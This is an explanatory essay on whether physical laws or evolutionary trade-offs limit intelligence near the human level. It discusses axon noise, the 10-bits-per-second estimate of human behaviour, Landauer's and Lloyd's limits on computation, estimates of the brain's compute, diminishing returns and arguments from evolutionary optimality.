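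The number of false pulses a brain can tolerate depends on its coding scheme, the way its cells represent information in signals. Suppose a cell responds only when two axons carrying the same message deliver pulses within 3 milliseconds of each other. If each axon is 100 nanometres wide and produces five false pulses a second at random, false pairs occur about 0.15 times a second. A single 200-nanometre axon produces about one false pulse a second and takes up twice as much space as the pair. The pair would be about 30 percent slower, and its less precise timing would cause the cell to miss some real signals. Even so, the best width depends on how the receiving cell interprets pulses.

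Some neurons, such as the light-sensitive cells of the eye, signal with a continuously varying voltage instead of pulses. Channel noise still affects them, but a limit based on false pulses does not apply to them.

A brain could improve even if its parts could not. *Constancy and trade-offs* reports that the width of local wiring in grey matter doesn't seem to change systematically with brain size. Mice and humans therefore have local wiring of about the same width, and the difference in their abilities must come largely from how many neurons they have and how those neurons connect. Since a mouse's axons are about as close to the noise limit as ours, being near that limit doesn't rule out a much more intelligent brain built from similar parts.

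### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews measurements from most of a century and concludes that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in about a billion. This gap suggests that the capacity of the brain's parts does not limit human thought, because if it did, the brain as a whole should work close to that capacity.

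One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To measure behaviour in bits, Zheng and Meister ask how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, and count only differences that matter to the task. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

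How hard the typist hits each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

Slow finger movements don't explain the result. In one competition, players study a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded. One record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements (the paper misprints the exponent as 16), or roughly 2⁶⁵, so the player took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second.

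The estimates for other tasks vary by a factor of about ten:

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Some of the higher figures are probably too high. The estimate for speech, for example, doesn't remove all the redundancy in language.

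Each of the eye's 6 million cones, the cells used for colour vision, can transmit about 270 bits a second, for a total of about 1.6 billion bits a second. Even a single neuron in the cortex, sending a few pulses a second at about two bits each, transmits information at roughly the same rate as a person's entire behaviour.

The amount of information axons can carry is therefore very unlikely to limit this rate. Unreliable neurons don't seem to limit it either. Zheng and Meister point out that a single neuron in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as precisely as the whole monkey. They also cite a simulated circuit that makes simple decisions with 2,000 neurons, and calculate that hundreds of these would fit in a square millimetre of cortex.

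They trace much of the gap to people thinking about one thing at a time, although nobody knows why they do. Chess grandmasters, for example, consider moves one after another, even though considering many at once would be a great advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits a second. That would change how the brain is arranged, but it wouldn't necessarily require better axons.

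Memory also seems to have spare capacity. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses could store at most 50 terabytes. Someone who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, and the whole genome would add less than 1 gigabyte. The 50 terabytes is a large overestimate, because it assumes that any combination of synapse strengths gives a working brain. But the gap is about 10,000-fold, so a better learning rule (the way experience changes synapses) could still store more in the same synapses.

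Faster axons and synapses might still shorten every thought, because delays add up when a brain takes steps one after another. Choosing the key that matches a lamp takes hundreds of milliseconds, while Cochrane's formulas give 17.5 milliseconds for a signal to reach every synapse in the brain. Much of the time spent choosing presumably goes on repeated exchanges between neurons, so either faster parts or fewer exchanges would reduce it.

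Nobody has identified what limits the speed of conscious thought, so nobody can know whether an engineer could remove that limit. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that nature seems to have built the limit in, and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it". He could be right, but this doesn't follow from the measurements.

Zheng and Meister suggest that humans may have evolved to think at only 10 bits a second because our ancestors' surroundings changed slowly enough for that to be sufficient. Processing information uses energy, and a faster mind might not have been worth the extra energy. They also estimate that a tethered fruit fly steers at only 0.62 bits a second in response to a moving scene, about a hundredth of what one neuron in a fly's visual system can carry about such motion. The fly's total rate may be higher in free flight, since the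 tethered fly could turn in only one dimension, but the gap between what neurons can carry and how fast an animal acts doesn't seem to be unique to humans.

### What does the figure leave out?

The size of the gap depends on what one counts. The billion bits are what the cones could transmit, much of it repetitive or irrelevant, while the 10 bits include only what matters to the task. The optic nerve, which carries the eye's output to the brain, has a capacity of at most 100 million bits a second, because the retina has already compressed the image. Zheng and Meister "conservatively" put the gap at a factor of a million in the first version of their preprint and later raised it to 100 million. Even the smaller figure is far too large to be measurement error.

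A more serious objection is that the measure ignores most of what the brain does to control the body. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second. It assumes 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, sampled ten times a second. This overestimates the information in movement because it treats each group's position as independent of the others and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier. But even a much lower figure could exceed 10 bits a second.

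Meister accepts that unconscious processing could be faster, but he told Neith in the Caltech magazine article *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that he had seen no evidence of it and would like to find a case. Jiang (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. A skilled Rubik's cube player chooses only a few moves a second, and each choice sets off practised finger movements that the spinal cord, cerebellum and sense of touch help to control. The 10 bits measure only the choices, not the work of carrying them out. On this view, much of the brain's capacity is already in use, so the gap is weaker evidence that neurons have capacity to spare.

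The measure also doesn't reflect the quality of a choice. In a typical chess position with about 30 legal moves, a beginner and a grandmaster each produce at most five bits with their move. The grandmaster's move is better but doesn't contain more information. A far more intelligent person might likewise type no faster than anyone else.

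## What do the laws of physics forbid, whatever a brain is made of?

The minimum width of an axon depends on the ion channels in its membrane, so it would not apply to a thinking system made of something else. Other limits hold for every material. No signal can travel faster than light, erasing information produces heat that must be carried away, and a given amount of energy can perform only a limited number of operations per second. These are limits on computation, and showing that they also limit intelligence takes a further argument.

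### The speed of light

A signal that has to travel a distance d takes at least

t = d / c

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. The formula assumes only that relativity is correct and that the signal takes the shortest path through empty space.

In the model by Cochrane and colleagues, a nerve signal travels at 10 metres a second and takes 10 milliseconds to cross a brain 10 centimetres wide. Light covers the same distance in a third of a nanosecond, about 30 million times faster. If signals travelled at the speed of light, they could cross a brain 3,000 kilometres wide in the same 10 milliseconds.

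Faster signals would also change which wiring is best. In that model, linking every unit of the brain directly to every other unit was impractically slow, because signals took at least 46 seconds to cross the brain. Light would cross even the 32-kilometre version, which allows for the bulk of the longer axons, in a tenth of a millisecond. With the model's 2 milliseconds for each step, the total would be 2.1 milliseconds, compared with 7.5 for human wiring at the speed of light. A 32-kilometre brain would be impractical, but the example shows that the delay from having too many connections comes mostly from slow axons.

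The time light takes to cross a machine matters more when the machine's parts are fast. An electronic switch that operates 3 billion times a second completes one step in the time light travels 10 centimetres. A much larger or faster machine would have to do most of its work in separate regions that communicate only occasionally.

### The heat from erasing a bit

To erase a bit, a computer resets a memory cell to 0 whatever the cell held before. Two possible states become one, and the cell no longer shows which it was. The laws of motion never merge two microscopic states, so the lost distinction has to survive somewhere else, usually in the random jostling of nearby molecules, which is heat. Around 1960 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy this takes:

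E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second

The relevant temperature for the brain is that of the blood and skull, which carry its heat away, as Carlsmith (2020) explains in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Erasing information takes less energy in colder surroundings, but refrigeration doesn't help, because pumping the heat out into a warm room uses at least as much energy as the cold saves.

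The formula applies only to irreversible operations, which lose information. According to *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing*, Landauer found that only these operations must release this much heat, whereas the mathematician John von Neumann reputedly thought that every elementary operation had to. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, is reversible because the input can be worked out from the output. AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, is irreversible because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

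In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could carry out any computation using only reversible operations, so in principle computation has no minimum energy use. But real computers make errors that they have to correct, and a computer that corrects ε wrong bits a second gives off at least ε × kT ln 2 watts of heat (Lloyd 2000, *Ultimate physical limits to computation*).

### Getting rid of the heat

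If a machine becomes twice as wide and its parts stay as densely packed, it produces eight times as much heat but has only four times the surface. In empty space, a surface of area A can radiate at most

P = σAT⁴

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. This assumes an ideal emitter with nothing warm nearby. A sphere the size of a human brain at body temperature could radiate about 31 watts, not much more than the brain uses.

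Pumped liquid removes far more heat. Water flowing at one litre a second and warming by 10 degrees carries away about 42 kilowatts. Designers can also spread the parts out, but signals then take longer to travel between them. Heat removal therefore limits how much computing fits into a small space, but it doesn't set a maximum for a machine that can grow.

Cooling also uses energy. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) gives this formula for the power available for computing in a large facility:

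usable power ≤ η × COP / (1 + COP) × total power

Here η is the fraction of power left after electrical losses, and COP is how many joules of heat the cooling system removes for each joule it uses. With 100 megawatts in total, 10 percent electrical losses and a COP of 4, the computers can use 72 megawatts. At body temperature, Landauer's formula would allow them 3.6 million times as many erasures a second as a 20-watt brain.

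### What a kilogram of matter can do

Lloyd calculated how fast a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could possibly run. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The maximum rate is therefore

2E / πħ operations a second

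A kilogram of matter has 9 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy (E = mc²), which limits it to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. This limit doesn't depend on the design, because dividing the energy among more parts makes each part slower.

The maximum memory is

S / (k ln 2) bits

where S is the greatest entropy the system can have, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are open to it. For Lloyd's computer this comes to about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

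Both figures assume that the computer converts all its mass into energy and controls that energy perfectly. Its memory would look like "a thermonuclear explosion". Even if only about one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and took part in 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total would be about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Nobody knows how to build such a machine. Getting information in and out would also be a serious problem, because reading a memory of 10²³ bits once at 10¹² bits a second would take more than 3,000 years.

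### How much does a brain compute?

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on how much computing power would be enough to match the human brain, given the right software. He measured computing power in floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps such as addition and multiplication on numbers in a format like scientific notation.

His main method starts by counting the signals between neurons. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he assumes that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and that its neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, so synapses receive 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ pulses a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each pulse, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

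Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and sees a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He stresses that neuroscientists don't agree. For example, scaling up from neural networks that imitate the retina gives an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

The erasure limit of 7 × 10²¹ a second is 7 million times 10¹⁵, but this doesn't mean that the brain could do 7 million times as much on the same energy. The 10¹⁵ is an estimate of what a computer might need to do the brain's work, and the brain itself may do nothing that resembles floating-point arithmetic. An arithmetic operation also has no fixed price in erasures:

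| Bits erased per arithmetic operation | Operations a second allowed by 20 watts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 10²¹ |
| 8 (arithmetic on 8-bit numbers) | about 10²¹ |
| Several hundred (digital multipliers in 2020) | about 10¹⁹ |
| 0 (fully reversible computing) | No limit from erasure |

Carlsmith illustrates the difference with the task of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a known product. Each product has only one such pair, so the answer contains the same information as the question. In theory, a computer could find the pair without erasing anything, although a large product would require a vast amount of arithmetic.

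Most of the experts Carlsmith cites on this point expected matching the brain to take far fewer arithmetic operations than the number of bit erasures the brain's energy would allow. One expert, Michael Frank, thought some of the brain's processes might be nearly reversible. Carlsmith finds the majority's view plausible but doesn't regard Landauer's principle as a clean upper limit on the brain's computation.

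Calculating the brain's energy use per signal avoids having to estimate how many arithmetic operations it performs. By Carlsmith's figures, the brain uses between 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 2 × 10⁻¹² joules for each pulse that reaches a synapse, roughly 7 million to 700 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Some of this energy keeps cells alive, and each arriving pulse may erase many bits, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the energy a better design could save.

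### From computation to intelligence

Deriving a ceiling on intelligence from these laws would require a formula that converts computation into intelligence and levels off near the amount of computation a human brain performs. No known derivation supplies one. Landauer's formula sets a minimum energy for each erasure, so a system with more power can erase more bits. Lloyd's maximum also rises in proportion to energy. Neither formula has a threshold at the human brain's power of about 20 watts or its mass of about 1.4 kilograms.

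Two recent attempts to connect physics with intelligence measure efficiency instead. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as

goal-directed work / information irreversibly processed

The work is the physical change an agent makes in pursuit of a goal. Fagan also extends Landauer's principle from energy to other conserved quantities, such as angular momentum.

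Two identical agents working separately do twice the work of one and process twice the information, so together they get the same score on Fagan's measure as one. A simple controller that opens a floodgate by flipping one bit might score higher than a mathematician who spends a year on a proof. The measure could be useful for comparing how efficiently systems act, but a limit on it would not limit how hard a problem a system can solve.

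*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measures in bits per joule for comparing systems under stated conditions, not a universal intelligence score. It describes limits on the scale of Landauer's as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

### Could more computation stop helping?

The laws of physics allow far more computation than a brain performs, but the extra computation might add little intelligence. If so, intelligence could have a ceiling near the human level in any material, even though nobody could derive that ceiling from the speed of light or the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

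Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is at or close to a limit, but also little reason why any limit must be far above us. He argues against the idea that machine intelligence will improve itself exponentially, though he still predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years.

One of Walsh's examples is a system in which each improvement is half as large as the last. If it starts at 100 and gains 50, then 25, then 12.5, it improves forever but never reaches 200. The ceiling depends heavily on how fast the gains shrink. If each gain were 90 percent of the last, the same system would approach 600. He offers the halving as an illustration and doesn't estimate the real rate.

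The returns could shrink because of the algorithm. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (Özkural, 2015) analyses a learner that starts with no knowledge and searches possible programs until it finds one that explains its data. Each extra bit in that program's length doubles the search. If the program runs in a single step, finding a program of H bits takes up to 2^(H+1) steps.

A system that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, would be guaranteed to find any program of up to 78 bits. At Lloyd's 10⁴⁰ operations a second, the limit would rise only to 161 bits. Even with 10¹²⁰ operations, Lloyd's estimate of the most that the whole universe may have performed, it would be only 397 bits, or about 50 characters of text.

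These returns are extremely poor, but people evidently learn far more than 78 bits in 32 years. They can do so because they start with some knowledge and learn in steps. Finding a 400-bit program all at once could take 5 × 10¹²⁰ steps. If the learner could find and check it in ten pieces of 40 bits each, the search would take at most about 2 × 10¹³. Özkural likewise concludes that learning has to build on earlier learning. How quickly the returns diminish therefore depends on how well problems break into parts, which physics alone doesn't determine.

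Some problems are also hard in ways that no algorithm can overcome. An undecidable problem is one that no general procedure can always solve, and Walsh notes that no increase in computing power changes this. In chaotic systems, small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubled every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times as precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

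Lack of data is another obstacle. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to gain knowledge. Testing whether a treatment prevents a disease over ten years takes ten years however fast doctors think, although a better thinker might choose a more promising treatment to test.

At some tasks, people can already do as well as is possible. An adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a more intelligent player could do no better. But this doesn't show that people are near the limit at science, planning or invention.

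Whether returns diminish depends on the scale used to measure them. Ord explains that chess players' Elo ratings are essentially logarithms of playing strength. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a chess program gained 400 points whenever its computing power rose tenfold, its rating would show sharply diminishing returns, but its odds against a fixed opponent would rise in proportion to its computing power.

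*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats the question as open for artificial intelligence. It estimates that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, capability rises tenfold a year if it is proportional to effective compute, but only one step a year if each equal step in capability requires ten times as much effective compute.

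Logarithmic returns would not by themselves put a ceiling on intelligence near the human level. Going from 10¹⁵ operations a second to Lloyd's 10⁴⁰ takes 25 tenfold increases. A human brain has about 3.4 times the volume of a chimpanzee's, which is about half a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. If computation grew with volume, and ability with the logarithm of computation, 25 tenfold increases would amount to about 47 times the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. This is not a forecast, because humans also differ from chimpanzees in how their brains are organised and in what they learn from one another, and machines may never approach 10⁴⁰. But for a ceiling to lie just above us, returns would have to diminish much faster than logarithmically, starting at about the human level.

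They could also fall off at different levels for different kinds of system. Ord's subject is a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems and progress speeds up. He lists six kinds of ceiling that could stop it:

- the limits of intelligence itself
- the limits of what a given amount of energy and matter can support
- the type of hardware, such as silicon chips
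- the type of algorithm, such as neural networks
- the available training data
- flaws in the starting system that make progress stall early

Growth could therefore level off well below what physics allows. A limit set by the type of hardware or algorithm is like the design maximum for primate brains, because a new type could raise it.

Ord uses a standard equation to show how growth levels off. If A is capability, k sets the speed of growth and K is the ceiling, then

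rate of growth = kA − kA²/K

When A is small, the second term hardly matters and growth is almost exponential. Growth stops when A reaches the ceiling, K. When A is 1 percent of K, growth is only 1 percent slower than it would be with no ceiling, so even with precise measurements of early progress, we could easily miss the ceiling or misjudge its height.

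## How does the argument slip from "evolution stopped" to "physics forbids"?

No known law of physics puts a ceiling on intelligence just above the human level, though the subtitle of Douglas Fox's 2011 article in Scientific American could easily suggest otherwise. Much of Fox's evidence concerns the disadvantages a better brain would have for an animal. Fox and the scientists he interviewed often distinguished these disadvantages from physical limits, and their qualifications help show which steps of the argument are weak.

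### What Fox argued

Fox finds a drawback to each obvious way to improve a brain. Larger brains use more energy and delay signals, thicker axons take up space, and very thin axons misfire. If the bundle of axons joining the brain's two halves grew fast enough to keep them equally well connected with no extra delay, it would push the halves so far apart that the gains would disappear.

These drawbacks are real, but they don't amount to physical prohibitions, even in the case of ion channels. Laughlin compared a channel to a gate on a spring. If the spring is loose, heat keeps knocking the gate open. A stiffer spring makes the gate more reliable, but the neuron must use more energy to open it. Neurons might therefore work with quieter channels, and perhaps thinner axons, in an animal that could supply the extra energy. The limit on axons that Laughlin calls physical is partly a compromise between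 noise and energy.

Fox was more explicit about the trade-offs in *How Physics Limits Intelligence* (2011), a Scientific American podcast about the article. He wondered whether an animal could give 30, 40 or 50 percent of its calories to its brain instead of 20. The host, Steve Mirsky, pointed out that babies do. Fox replied that a baby would not do very well on the African savanna, and that as the brain's share rises, the animal becomes "ecologically less and less plausible".

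That is a claim about fitness. Physics allows a brain to take 40 percent of the body's energy, since a five-year-old's brain takes 44 percent at rest. An adult with such a brain would have to eat more. On Fox's round figure of 2,000 kilocalories a day, a brain that takes 20 percent uses 400 and the rest of the body uses 1,600. If the rest of the body stays the same, a brain that takes 40 percent uses about 1,070, and the person has to eat about 2,670. At Herculano-Houzel's 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, the extra food would support about 110 billion more neurons, which is more than the human brain has now. Finding another 670 kilocalories every day could be a serious problem for a forager in a bad season, but it would be easy for someone who lives near a supermarket.

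Fox told Mirsky that energy would not set a hard limit like the speed of light. He compared it to holding a hand over a flame, which hurts more the longer it lasts but has no fixed time limit. Humans need not be at the maximum for brains made of neurons, he said, though he thought they might not be far from it. Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, likewise told Fox to expect diminishing returns from adding brain cells.

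Fox's last suggestion has even less to do with physical limits. Language, writing and the internet let people store knowledge outside their heads and share it, so individuals may have had less to gain from being cleverer. If that is why brains stopped growing, a better brain could still be physically possible.

### How the qualifications disappeared

Later that year, Reville summarised Fox's article for Irish Times readers in *Have we reached the limit of our intelligence?* He told them to expect little or no further improvement in human intelligence, because "basic physical laws" would probably prevent it.

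Reville kept Fox's "probably" and mentioned diminishing returns, but left out Laughlin's doubt that brains face any hard limit. He also wrote that a growing brain "quickly runs into limits" set by energy use, without explaining that these limits depend on how much food an animal can get. Most of what he wrote has a basis in Fox's article, but it is still misleading because it presents physics as the obstacle without explaining that physics mostly makes better brains need more energy.

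### The argument step by step

Neither Fox nor Reville sets the argument out formally. To get from the evidence in the article to a ceiling on all intelligence, it would have to go roughly like this:

1. Every way of making a brain more capable uses more energy or space, delays signals or adds noise.
2. Beyond some point, a more capable brain is therefore not worth having.
3. The human brain is near that point.
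4. Therefore, the human brain cannot become much more capable.
5. Bees, octopuses, crows and people have the same basic brain circuits, so those circuits are the best possible.
6. Therefore, no brain made of neurons could be much more capable than ours.
7. Therefore, nothing could be much more intelligent than a person.

Fox defends the claims about rising resource demands and says that the shared circuits are "perhaps" optimal. He doesn't claim that nothing could be more intelligent than a person, and he points out that engineers can start again with a new technology when the old one reaches its limits.

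The argument first slips when "not worth having" becomes "cannot". If selection stopped enlarging the brain because the drawbacks grew too large, a somewhat larger brain would still have been more capable, as the marginal argument shows. Fox also reports evidence that some people have better-connected brains than others. In 2009 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues found that people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. A team that included Edward Bullmore found a similar pattern for working memory in 29 people. These are correlations in small studies, but they suggest that the typical human brain is not the best possible, even within the basic human design. Bullmore concluded that intelligence requires a brain to use energy and space for long connections.

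The argument then moves from the human brain to any brain made of neurons. Hofman's estimate, for example, can't support this step because it holds the primate design constant. Fox reports that primates can pack far more neurons than rodents into a large brain because most neurons in the primate cortex get hardly any larger as the brain grows, a 2007 finding by Jon Kaas and colleagues. Another change in how neurons grow might move the limit again.

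Fox's article doesn't support the final step, from limits on neurons to limits on any physical system. Its evidence about ion channels and axons doesn't apply to systems without them.

### Do shared circuits mean optimal circuits?

Gerhard Roth told Fox that the circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events have the same basic arrangement in honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals. Fox suggests that life may have arrived at an "optimal neural blueprint". When separate lineages evolve the same solution, it is often a good one and may leave little room for improvement.

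But the animals might share these circuits because they inherited them from a common ancestor. Fox himself calls the blueprint "evolutionarily entrenched", and a design that lineages can't change will be widespread whether or not it is the best. Every vertebrate embryo makes a notochord, for instance, but that doesn't show that a notochord is the best way to start building a spinal cord.

If the lineages instead arrived at these circuits independently, the circuits are probably good at finding food and the way home on the energy an animal can gather. This is only weak evidence about whether they are the best circuits for mathematics, because bees and octopuses never needed to do any.

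A honeybee has about a million neurons, compared with a person's 86 billion. If both brains use the same basic arrangement, that arrangement allows enormous differences in ability, so its presence in both can't show that the human brain has reached the top of that range.

### Are the costs themselves physics?

A defender of the argument could reply that the distinction between a burden and an impossibility is artificial here. Energy, heat and delay are physical quantities, and a nerve pulse uses energy in every environment. If physics makes a larger brain more burdensome, and that burden stopped brains from growing, then physics stopped them from growing.

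This is the best way to rescue the argument, and the part about physical quantities is true. But physics and the design of neurons determine only how much energy a brain uses. The environment determines how many offspring an animal loses by using that energy. In the earlier invented example, c stood for the fitness lost per litre of brain. If food were the only cost, c would be a product of two numbers:

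c = e × p

The energy that a litre of brain uses is e, and p is the fitness lost for each unit of energy. With human neurons, e is about 380 kilocalories a day in any environment, but p is higher where food is scarcer. If p halves, so does c, and the best brain size in the example quadruples, even though the physics hasn't changed.

Physics therefore helps determine which brain size maximizes fitness without ruling out a larger brain, just as gravity helps determine the most profitable height for an office tower without making another storey impossible.

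Delays work the same way. Fox writes that signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's, so an elephant has to rely less on reflexes and plan more of its steps. How much this reduces fitness depends on how often the animal has to react quickly.

The reply is right that a steep enough rise in energy needs could stop biological evolution almost as effectively as a physical limit. If a slightly better brain needed ten times as much energy, no ancestor of ours could have fed it. But anyone who makes this argument has to show that energy needs rise that steeply, and the brain that Fox found ecologically implausible would need only a third more food.

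### Would selection already have produced a better brain?

The argument would also work if selection had already produced every possible improvement. The lack of a more capable human brain would then be evidence that one could not exist.

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turn this assumption into a question they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. If a change to the human body would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved to have it? They think the question deserves a serious answer, because evolved systems are complicated and poorly understood, and even ordinary medicine often does harm. But they think the question has a good answer for many proposed changes. The trade-offs may have changed since our ancestors' time, people may value something other than fitness, or evolution may have been unable to produce the change.

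All three answers could apply to brain size, but the first is probably the strongest. Food is far easier to get than it was for hunter-gatherers, caesarean sections make it safer to deliver a baby with a large head, and a long childhood is much less dangerous than it used to be. Bostrom and Sandberg consider hypothetical treatments that would moderately increase brain growth in the womb or slightly prolong it in infancy. They conclude that these would meet the challenge, because most of the drawbacks that made such changes harmful to our ancestors have lessened.

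A slightly larger brain would probably bring only a modest gain in intelligence. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability in people, and *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the chapter, puts it at about 0.4. If brain size caused the whole correlation, a brain one standard deviation (roughly 10 percent) larger than average would add 5 or 6 IQ points. The true effect could be smaller, since good childhood nutrition, for example, might improve both brain size and test scores. But if brains of the present human size had already reached the physical maximum of intelligence, we would not expect larger ones to do better at all.

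The benefits of intelligence have changed too. Writing is only about 5,500 years old, and Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that hunter-gatherers rarely needed to count beyond five or ten. Abstract reasoning now matters much more for earning a living and managing everyday life. It may not matter more for fitness, however, since Bostrom and Sandberg note that IQ is negatively correlated with fertility in many modern societies.

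People can still want abilities that reduce their fitness. They use contraception because it reduces the number of children they have, and someone might similarly welcome better mathematical ability even if it led to a smaller family. Bostrom and Sandberg add that anyone who proposes such a change should be able to explain how it would have reduced fitness, and then judge that effect acceptable. If nobody can explain it, the hidden drawback may be a serious disease. Biologists already know several drawbacks of a larger brain, including a greater need for food, difficult births and slow growth, but they may not have found them all.

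### Improvements that evolution could not reach

Evolution can also miss improvements that would have raised fitness. Living cells probably could not make a titanium skeleton or a fast silicon chip, however useful these might be. Sometimes a lineage is stuck at a local optimum, where every small change lowers fitness although a large one would raise it. Bostrom and Sandberg give the appendix as an example. People might have survived better without one, but a smaller appendix gets infected more easily, so selection could not gradually remove it.

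New mutations also spread slowly. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that one with a fitness advantage of 0.1 percent would take 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to go from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it. They describe this mutation as recessive, but the figure fits one that helps even people with a single copy. A recessive one would take far longer, because at first hardly anyone would have the two copies needed for an effect. Even a mutation that helps with a single copy would have risen only from 0.01 percent to about 0.015 percent in the 10,000 years since farming began. Brain size could evolve faster, because people already differ in many genes that affect it.

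These obstacles are a problem for the argument that physics has capped the brain. The neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert told Fox that evolution has to work with existing parts, like someone building a battleship out of modified aeroplane parts. Fox rightly gives this as a reason to doubt that much smarter brains will evolve, but it also implies that there may be better designs that no lineage could reach. Someone who argues for a physical cap can't consistently claim both that evolution is stuck with old parts and that it would have found any better brain.

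### Algernon's Law

Yudkowsky's *Algernon's Law* (1996) raised a similar challenge earlier. According to the law, "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". The law is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose intelligence rises sharply after an operation and then collapses.

The reasoning is that a simple change that greatly increased intelligence would probably have occurred as a mutation at some point. Without a serious drawback, it would have spread to everyone. Any such change that people still lack must therefore have had a drawback that outweighed the benefit for our ancestors.

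The words "simple" and "evolutionary" both limit what the law covers. It doesn't rule out a complicated enhancement, and Yudkowsky suggests that engineers could combine changes that are harmful one at a time but compensate for one another. It also doesn't rule out a simple enhancement that is bad for reproduction but good for the person. In a mailing-list exchange, *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, a correspondent objected that harm to his genes was not harm to him. Yudkowsky answered that the law was a guideline, like Murphy's Law in engineering, for people to know about before they tried to get round it. He had also written in the original essay that it was not a physical law like the limit on the speed of light, a contrast Laughlin and Fox later drew too.

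*The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak* (JanBrauner, 2019) describes a common argument against such research: better thinking is better, so evolution has already optimised it, so simple changes to brain chemistry are unlikely to help. The first step is ambiguous, because better thinking can benefit the thinker without leading to more descendants.

JanBrauner replies that iodine supplements and coffee both seem to work. Iodine supplementation is a simple change that selection could not provide, since no mutation can put iodine into soil that lacks it. But it mostly prevents harm from a deficiency, so it is weaker evidence that healthy brains can be improved. Coffee does help healthy people, although the effect is temporary and it can make them sleep less.

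*Messing with the mind* (Saniotis, Henneberg and colleagues, 2014) argues that drugs and devices connected to the brain won't produce "augmented" brains, because scientists don't understand well enough how evolution shaped the networks behind human thought. The paper was right that no such device had yet raised anyone's abilities above the natural range. But scientists' ignorance is only a reason to expect attempts to be difficult and risky. It can't show that they will never succeed, because scientists may learn more later.

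### Trade-offs within a mind

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked in 2011 why people aren't smarter already. They argued that more of a mental ability isn't always better, even when it uses no extra food. Too much concentration, for example, can be as harmful as too little, because a person also has to know when to give up on one approach and try another.

They describe this as a problem of when to switch. Let F(t) be what a person has gained after t seconds on a task, with the gains slowing as time passes, and let T be the time it takes to switch to another task. The average gain per second is highest when

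F′(t) = F(t) / (t + T)

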